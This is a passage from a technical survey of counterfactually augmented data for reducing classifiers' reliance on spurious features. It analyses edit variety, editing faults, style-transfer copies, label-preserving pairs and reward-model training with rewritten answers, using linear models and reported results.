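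Variety in the edits may partly explain why CAD has worked better for film reviews than for short sentence pairs. Two workers who edited the same review often changed different parts of it, and in the model this helps because their edits cover different causal features. In a short sentence pair, changing one word is often enough, and workers who have found an easy change can reuse it hundreds of times. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test would compare reviews whose editors all changed the same kind of expression with an equal number whose editors changed different kinds.

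Collecting more edits does not seem to add enough variety. On MNLI, Joshi and He found that CAD did better than ordinary SNLI pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with CAD levelled off and ordinary pairs did better. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who found no advantage with 8,300 pairs. For question answering, CAD did about as well as ordinary questions when the training set had around 1,000 examples, but its score on MultiRC then fell as the set grew. Joshi and He suspect that the network overfits to the few kinds of edit in the data.

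Noise could explain part of this, since the edits should help less as any noise from a limited sample shrinks. But shrinking noise does not explain why a classifier trained on CAD does worse than one trained on ordinary data. That would happen only if the spurious associations still hold in the new source or the edits removed something useful.

### Better pretraining

If observation noise stands for a network's imperfect representations, as Kaushik and colleagues propose, better pretraining should mean less noise, less reliance on spurious features and smaller gains from edits. Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa on the inference data and tested both on MNLI. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT.

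| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 59.7 | 73.8 |
| CAD | 60.2 | 70.0 |

BERT's gain of 0.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation between its runs with CAD, which was 1.0. RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is about three times the standard deviation of its runs. The difference is in the direction the noise explanation predicts, but less noise alone should bring the gain closer to zero, not turn it into a loss.

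If spurious associations persist in MNLI, they would produce a loss, but the noisier network should lose more because the spurious feature helps it more. In the two-class model with θ = 0.5, complete edits lower accuracy by 1.4 points without noise and by 3.3 points when noise of variance 1 affects the causal features. BERT should therefore have lost more than RoBERTa, but it did not.

Incomplete edits and noise together do reproduce the pattern. The next table assumes that editors change 40 percent of the causal signal, that noise of the given variance affects both causal features in training and testing, and that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label in the new source.

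| Noise variance | No edits | Incomplete edits (m = 0.4) | Complete edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58.8% | 62.4% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 73.6% | 84.1% |

When there is a lot of noise, a network trained on the unedited data relies so heavily on the spurious feature that removing it helps more than losing a causal feature hurts. Without noise, the network is already good, and the same edits harm it because losing the causal feature matters more.

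That does not show that RoBERTa has less noise than BERT. If RoBERTa relied less on the spurious feature for any other reason, edits would also have to change a larger share of the causal signal. Joshi and He's own explanation does not mention noise. In their account, larger pretrained networks can learn a causal feature from the few ordinary examples that show it, so ordinary SNLI pairs already teach RoBERTa a variety of causal features that the edits do not cover.

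The sentiment results are less consistent. In the later paper by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT gained an average of 5.3 points across Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, helped by a large gain on Twitter, while the BiLSTM, which had no pretraining, gained 3.9. This contradicts the prediction. In the 2019 paper, however, the BiLSTM gained 12.8 points on average, while BERT gained 4.3 and ELMo, which also uses pretrained representations, gained 1.7. Those figures fit the prediction, but the SVM's gain of only 4.5 points without any pretraining does not.

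Two papers with largely the same training data thus give opposite answers. Qiu and colleagues later measured average gains of 0.9 points for BERT and 0.5 for RoBERTa, which agrees with the prediction, but the difference between these gains is too small to be strong evidence. Better evidence would come from estimating the noise in each network directly and checking whether it predicts the gain, using the same edits and test sets throughout.

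### Associations that the edits add

Editors who rely on a few easy changes can also create or strengthen spurious associations. Negation is the clearest case. In SNLI, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" is already more likely to contradict its premise than to follow from it. Edits can strengthen this association because inserting a negation is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. "No" is among the words that workers inserted most often for this purpose, according to the 2019 paper by Kaushik and colleagues.

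Joshi and He found that a larger share of hypotheses with a negation word were labeled as contradictions in CAD than in the original data. They then measured the effect on RoBERTa with two sets of examples in which this association fails. One is a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label. The other contains MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions.

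| Training data | Stress test | MNLI pairs with misleading negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| CAD | 49.6 | 55.7 |

CAD lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on each. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 4.6 points, but Huang and colleagues independently found the same effect. Their networks trained on CAD did worse on the stress test than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, even though CAD contains all of those originals and about 6,600 further pairs.

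The linear model helps to explain this. Editing protects a classifier only from relying on features that editors leave alone, because those appear with both labels. A word that editors insert to create one label, such as "not" for contradiction, appears mostly with that label. The association between "not" and contradiction is partly causal, since negating a statement produces a contradiction if the premise says the statement is true. But a classifier that learns to predict contradiction from "not" alone has learned a shortcut from a word that the theory treats as causal.

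CAD has a similar problem with word overlap. Among pairs where more than 90 percent of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, Joshi and He found a larger share of entailments in CAD than in the originals. They could not measure any harm from this, because RoBERTa scored below 10 percent on the test pairs where high overlap is misleading, whether it was trained on CAD or on the originals.

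### Edits by language models

Language models can now write the edits, which removes most of the cost that concerned Khashabi and colleagues. It is less clear whether their edits are more varied than those of crowdworkers. *SALAD* (2025) argues that language models produce varied sentence patterns even with a simple prompt. However, its prompt directs the model to words whose parts of speech have a large effect on a classifier's accuracy, and for natural language inference it requests only changes between entailment and contradiction. Such guidance could leave the same causal features unedited in every example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) keeps the hypothesis fixed and asks for a minimal change to the premise. This prevents the wording of the hypothesis from giving away the label, but does not by itself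 vary the changes to the premise.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined edits by the language models Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and Llama3.3 in six languages. The models often added a negation and left the rest of the text nearly unchanged, especially in languages such as English and German, where negation is simple to mark. The same pattern strengthened the negation shortcut in the human edits. Such edits also often fail to change the label.

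Wang and colleagues then used the edits to train a multilingual version of BERT. On English inference pairs, accuracy rose from 68.7 percent to between 69.9 and 71.7 when the training data was in English, and from 72.2 to between 73.5 and 74.6 when it covered all six languages. The training sets with edits were also larger, so these gains do not show that an edited copy helps more than a new example would. Adding English edits to English training data lowered accuracy on Arabic, Spanish and Hindi pairs with all three editing models, by up to 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits do not reliably improve accuracy or robustness.

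In this study, language models wrote the edits but a much older kind of network learned from them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current language model would perform as the classifier if trained on CAD. If noise falls with better pretraining, the two-class model predicts that narrow edits would harm a current language model more than they harmed RoBERTa. Testing this would require fine-tuning models of several strengths on equally large sets of ordinary examples, edits of one kind, and edits of many kinds.

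Editing the spurious feature instead would avoid the problem. If an editor reversed x₂ and kept the label, the spurious feature would no longer be associated with the label, but every causal feature still would be. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the shortcut in this way, though in test examples rather than training data. In one task, classifying occupations, a language model changes or removes every sign of a person's gender. Such edits require the researcher to know beforehand which feature is spurious, whereas editors who rewrite a review to flip its verdict do not need to know that "horror" is spurious.

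## Edits that are wrong or change the spurious feature too

An incomplete edit changes too few of the causal features. Other edits, especially those written by a program, may leave text that still fits its old label, change the spurious feature along with the causal one, or produce nonsense. In the linear models, some of these faults do much more harm than others.

### What each fault does to the fit

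The two-class model from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* can represent all of them, although Joshi and He use it only for incomplete edits. With all means and variances set to 1, a correct copy with the new label y′ has a causal feature x₁ = y′ + e₁ and a spurious feature x₂ = −y′ + e₂. Adding these copies cancels the covariance between x₂ and the label. The table shows the results with unlimited data when half of the copies are faulty. The last two columns give accuracy on a source where x₂ is unrelated to the label and on one where the relation is reversed.

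| Fault in half of the copies | Faulty copy | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Accuracy, no relation | Accuracy, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.500 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Neither feature flips | −y′ + e₁, −y′ + e₂ | 0.267 | −0.067 | 83.4% | 88.7% |
| Text is nonsense | e₁, e₂ | 0.417 | 0.083 | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| Both features flip | y′ + e₁, y′ + e₂ | 0.467 | 0.133 | 83.2% | 75.4% |
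| Only the spurious feature flips | −y′ + e₁, y′ + e₂ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| No copies at all | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 76.0% | 50.0% |

If neither feature flips, the training set contains the same text twice with opposite labels. The two examples cancel exactly, so the main drawback is having fewer useful pairs. If both features flip, the copy resembles another ordinary review, and x₂ keeps half its covariance with the label.

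The most harmful edit changes "horror" to "romance", leaves "awful" in place and relabels the review as positive. If a fraction *a* of the copies have this fault, the classifier's weights are (1−*a*)/2 on x₁ and *a*/2 on x₂. At *a* = 0.5 the copies give no benefit, and above that the classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature.

The cancellation does not depend on observation noise, but noise increases the accuracy lost when the cancellation is imperfect. Suppose both features flip in half of the copies, and x₁ has noise of variance 1 in training and testing. The weights become 0.304 and 0.174, and accuracy on the reversed source is 61.1 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for correct copies. The loss is 15 points, up from 9 without noise, so edits need to be more accurate when x₁ is noisy.

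### Sentiment flipped by style transfer

Style-transfer systems rewrite a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, and ideally keep the rest of its content. Kaushik et al. tested whether such systems could replace human editors. They used four systems, from Hu et al. (2017), Li et al. (2018), Sudhakar et al. (2019) and Madaan et al. (2020), to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They then trained the same four classifiers as in their comparison of CAD with original reviews. The table averages accuracy over Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

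| Training data | SVM | Naive Bayes | BiLSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAD | 77.2 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 73.2 | 73.4 | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Originals and copies by Hu's system | 68.2 | 71.9 | 62.7 | 80.8 |
| Originals and copies by Li's system | 62.8 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| Originals and copies by Sudhakar's system | 64.3 | 69.0 | 58.6 | 78.1 |
| Originals and copies by Madaan's system | 72.8 | 72.9 | 62.3 | 76.5 |

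CAD does better in all 48 combinations of system, classifier and test source, by 1.6 to 21.5 points. Kaushik and colleagues also write that the flipped copies often gave better out-of-domain performance than original data of the same size, but in their scores the copies did better in only 8 of the 48 comparisons, six on Twitter, two on Yelp and none on Amazon. The SVM and Naive Bayes never did better with the copies.

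Four of those eight gains depend on a poor baseline. The BiLSTM trained on 3,400 originals scored 50.7 on Twitter, about chance, and all four systems beat it. In the noise experiment, a BiLSTM trained on half as many originals with no added noise scored 59.3 on Twitter, higher than any of the four systems.

The scores from the noise experiment can also be used to compare training on 1,700 originals alone with training on about the same number plus flipped copies. Adding the copies lowered accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons for the SVM, BiLSTM and BERT. The two experiments may have used different settings, but it is still surprising that accuracy fell so often when the training sets were twice as large.

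With unlimited data, the two-class model predicts such losses only if most copies flip the spurious feature and leave the causal one unchanged. That could happen, because a system that learns from labeled reviews which words to change could pick "horror" as easily as "awful". The model also leaves out other possible causes, such as stock phrases that a system inserts whenever it writes a negative review, or failed flips that leave too few useful pairs.

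Kaushik and colleagues did not measure which fault was most common. They could find out by training a classifier on the copies alone and testing it separately on original and human-revised reviews, because the two-class model predicts a different pair of accuracies for each kind of copy.

| What the copies change | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on human-revised reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the causal feature | 50.0% | 92.1% |
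| Neither feature | 7.9% | 50.0% |
| Both features | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| Only the spurious feature | 50.0% | 7.9% |

These results support human editing, but they don't bear on whether noise made the classifier rely on spurious words in the first place.

The four systems also date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models write far more fluent text. They would produce nonsense less often, but they could still change the genre along with the verdict.

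### Changing the wrong sentence

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) analyses a method that makes edits automatically and often chooses the wrong text to change. The data are reviews that cover several aspects of a product, such as the smell and taste of a beer. The task is to predict the rating for smell from the sentences about smell. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so sentences about taste are a spurious feature.

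A network selects one sentence from each review and predicts the rating from that sentence alone. The program then copies each review, replacing the selected sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite rating. It trains a new network on the originals and copies, uses that network to make better copies, and repeats.

Two rates describe the errors. The program removes the wrong sentence with probability α, and it inserts a sentence about the right aspect with probability β. Let smell and taste each predict the label better than chance by some margin in the original data. In the combined data, smell keeps a share

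(1 + β − α)/2

of its margin, and taste keeps a share

(1 + α − β)/2.

The shares add up to 1, so any part of the margin that smell loses through errors is a part that taste keeps.

This explains why an edit that produces nonsense can do less harm than one that changes the wrong sentence. Suppose a positive review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." The program wrongly selects the second sentence and replaces it with "It tastes terrible", and the copy gets a negative label. A great smell now appears with both labels, so the edit has removed the association between smell and label, which should stay. Taste still agrees with the label in both reviews, so the association that should go remains.

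If the program instead replaces the second sentence with "It smells terrible", the copy contradicts itself. Plyler and Chi assume that such a copy carries no information about the label in either aspect. The original still carries information in both, so smell and taste each keep half of their margin. This is better than losing the whole margin for smell or keeping the whole margin for taste. The assumption may be too pessimistic, because a classifier could learn that "smells terrible" accompanies negative labels despite the contradiction. But contradictory text could also harm a pretrained network in ways that this analysis ignores, as random words seem to have harmed BERT.

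Plyler and Chi count the augmentation as successful if the label loses more mutual information with taste than with smell. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.) In one of their examples, smell predicts the label 90 percent of the time and taste 85 percent. By their formulas, success then requires β to exceed α by about 0.26. If the program inserts the wrong aspect as often as it selects the wrong sentence, so that β = 1 − α, the augmentation can still succeed when the program selects the wrong sentence up to 37 percent of the time. If the program always inserts the right aspect, that limit rises to 74 percent.

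The two limits on errors are much lower when the spurious feature is weak. If smell predicts the label 95 percent of the time and taste only 70 percent, they fall to about 7 and 14 percent, because there is little spurious information to remove and much causal information to lose. Film reviews may resemble this case, since their unedited words predict the label only weakly. In that case, automatic edits with a moderate error rate could easily do more harm than good, which fits the style-transfer results.

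Repeated rounds help only if the selector's starting error rate is low enough. Plyler and Chi simulated a selector that sees 35 examples and picks whichever aspect agrees with the label more often. When the error rate started at 27 percent, the errors quickly disappeared. When it starts above a threshold, each round makes the next selector worse, until only taste predicts the label.

They tested the method on beer and hotel reviews and measured precision, the percentage of selected sentences that human annotators had also assigned to the right aspect. The first three columns show the results for beers, and the last three show the results for hotels.

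| Training data | Appearance | Smell | Palatability | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 47.5 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| One round of copies | 62.9 | 77.8 | 24.7 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| Repeated rounds | 66.6 | 93.6 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 74.0 | 56.0 |

The gains for smell and location are clear. For palatability, the first selector chose the wrong sentence 77 percent of the time, and one round barely helped, as expected when the initial error rate is above the threshold. The average later rose to 37.6, but over three runs with a standard deviation of 21.0. The experiment shows that the copies help a network find the right text, but Plyler and Chi did not measure accuracy on other sources, so it does not show that the copies produce the gains seen with CAD.

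Plyler and Chi use "noisy interventions" to mean errors in the edits. Their selector confuses smell with taste because it has few examples. This is close to Kaushik and colleagues' idea that a limited sample acts like noise. But the selector reads every sentence correctly, and the improvement comes entirely from weakening the association between taste and the label.

### Pairs that should receive the same prediction

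An editor can also change the spurious feature and keep the label. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which adds a copy of each example as it would have been if the spurious feature had taken another value. In the two-class model, this copy has x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = −y + e₂. These features have the same relation to the label as in a correct label-flipping copy, so training on the combined set again gives weights of 1/2 and 0.

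Label-preserving edits require the editor to list the non-causal features that vary, and label-flipping edits do not. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) treats label-preserving edits as transformations that leave the causal feature unchanged. It borrows the condition that, for there to be enough of these edits, a finite chain of them must connect any two inputs with the same causal content. Swapping genres would therefore not be enough if reviews also differed in, say, their references to a film's budget. The paper attributes poor performance on new sources to confounding, which the added examples remove, and this argument does not depend on the causal feature being noisy.

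*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses label-preserving pairs without adding them to the training data. Its method, called Noisy Counterfactual Matching in an earlier version of the paper, requires a linear classifier to ignore the directions in which the two members of each pair differ. If a pair differs only in x₂, the classifier cannot use x₂. The members of a CAD pair differ in x₁, so the method would remove the causal feature instead.

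The earlier version assumes a linear causal model in which hidden variables produce both the input and the label. The causes of the label work the same way in every environment, but the mechanisms behind all other variables, including effects of the label, may change. If a reviewer's opinion produces the words, "awful" is an effect of the label, so it counts as spurious under this model. The later version avoids this problem by assuming only that some set of directions in the input has the same relation to the label in every environment.

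With exact pairs, the method needs only as many pairs as there are independent spurious directions. Real pairs also differ in other ways. Two photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds may show it in different poses, and a classifier that had to ignore every difference would lose useful information. Bai and colleagues therefore remove only the r directions in which the pairs differ most. If r matches the true number of spurious directions, their bound for a logistic classifier with weights θ becomes

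test loss ≤ training loss + 2·‖θ‖·√λ₁·‖ε‖/σ.

Here λ₁ measures the largest shift in the spurious features between training and test, ε is the error in the pair differences, and σ is the strength of the weakest spurious direction in the exact differences. The bound holds if ε is less than about 29 percent of σ. The printed condition could never hold, because it has the strength of the strongest direction in the exact differences where ε should be. Choosing r too small leaves a spurious direction in use, and choosing it too large raises the training loss.

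The noise in this bound is again in the edits. The later version proves that the harm from pair errors shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, if the errors are independent, average zero and are equally large in every direction. By contrast, observation noise in x₁ biases the weights at any sample size, and so do systematic pair errors. If every change of x₂ by one unit also changes x₁ by 0.5, the method removes the wrong direction and leaves weights on x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to −0.5, however many pairs there are.

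Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features, 20 of them spurious, and found that 20 exact pairs were enough to reach the best possible accuracy. They also trained linear classifiers on image features from CLIP, a pretrained network.

| Training method | Coloured digits, training source | Coloured digits, test | Birds, average | Birds, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pairs | 85.2 | 9.3 | 88.5 | 78.1 |
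| Randomly matched pairs | 79.4 | 17.6 | 80.4 | 26.9 |
| Most similar images as pairs | 73.6 | 64.9 | 89.2 | 52.1 |
| Constructed pairs | 74.0 | 69.3 | 86.4 | 81.2 |

In the digits, colour predicts the label during training but mostly predicts the wrong one at test. Constructed pairs brought performance close to that of a classifier trained on the test source, which scored 73.0. For the birds, using poor pairs was far worse than using none, probably because two randomly chosen images also differ in the bird.

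In Bai and colleagues' results, the method ties with an alternative on two datasets, although they write that it outperforms all the alternatives on every dataset. LISA, which blends training examples and needs no such pairs, also scored 69.3 on the digits, and another matching method tied on a third dataset.

The digits provide no evidence about observation noise. Even a network that recognised shapes perfectly could predict the label from shape only 75 percent of the time, so colour would still be useful in training. The pairs help by removing colour from the classifier's input.

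*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) combines both kinds of edit. People marked the part of each image that determines its label, for example with a box around the object. A program then altered the marked part to create images without the original label, and altered the rest to create images that kept it. These marks reduce the risk of editing the wrong feature, which was the most harmful fault in the two-class model. Chang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods when the spurious correlations no longer hold.

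### Rewritten answers for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or choose among its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one. If the preferred answers are usually longer, it may learn to reward length instead of accuracy. Editing only the causal feature is difficult here, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer too.

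*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome to deal with this. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make each one better or worse in a single attribute. Crome pairs each rewritten answer with its original and labels the better one as preferred.

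Crome also adds tied pairs. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or formatting should not affect the score.

A linear example shows why the ties help. Suppose each rewrite improves quality by 1 unit and adds 0.5 units of length, and the reward model should score the better answer 1 point higher. Any weights w₁ on quality and w₂ on length that satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 fit these pairs perfectly. The smallest such weights are w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, so the model rewards length although every preference label is correct. The answers in a tied pair differ in length by the same amount but are equal in quality, so they should get equal scores. This requires w₂ = 0, and therefore w₁ = 1.

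For a tied pair with a score difference of Δ, the intended loss is

−½·[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where σ is the logistic function. It is smallest at Δ = 0. (The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would reward large differences.)

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that edits to causal attributes let a sparse regression recover the true reward even with many spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that the edits are ideal and that the spurious attributes do not depend on the causal ones, so it excludes cases where improving an answer also makes it longer. The support for ties comes from the experiments.

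They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also augments the data, using three base models and two types of reward model. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better answer, Crome beat RRM in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. With the largest base model, Gemma-2-9B, one type of reward model scored 81.2 with ordinary training, 82.5 with RRM and 87.8 with Crome. The gains were largest on safety questions, at 6.5 to 12.4 points. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat questions in five of the six comparisons, and worse on difficult chat questions in three.

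The safety gains are somewhat unexpected, because a harmful answer remains harmful when attached to an unrelated question. Labeling a pair that includes such an answer as a tie could teach the reward model to ignore the harm. The pairs that differ in a causal attribute apparently outweighed this effect.

In an ablation, every version with ties did better than the version with only causal rewrites on both RewardBench and reWordBench, which adds paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve meaning. This is evidence that changing causal attributes alone was not enough. How much more robust Crome is than RRM is less clear. When a different language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, Crome scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench, compared with 82.5 and 64.7 for RRM. Crome would have scored 66.7 on reWordBench if it had lost the same proportion of its accuracy as RRM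 did, so about two thirds of its 3.2-point advantage there reflects higher accuracy in general.

According to Srivastava and colleagues, the reward model learns to reward length because length and quality are correlated in the training pairs, and the ties work by breaking that correlation. This explanation does not assume any noise in the causal attributes.

Crome keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. These pairs are the most informative if the edits are correct. But when a rewrite labelled as an improvement failed to improve the answer, that also looks like a pair the model gets wrong. The filter would therefore raise the share of faulty edits in the training data unless a separate check removed them first.
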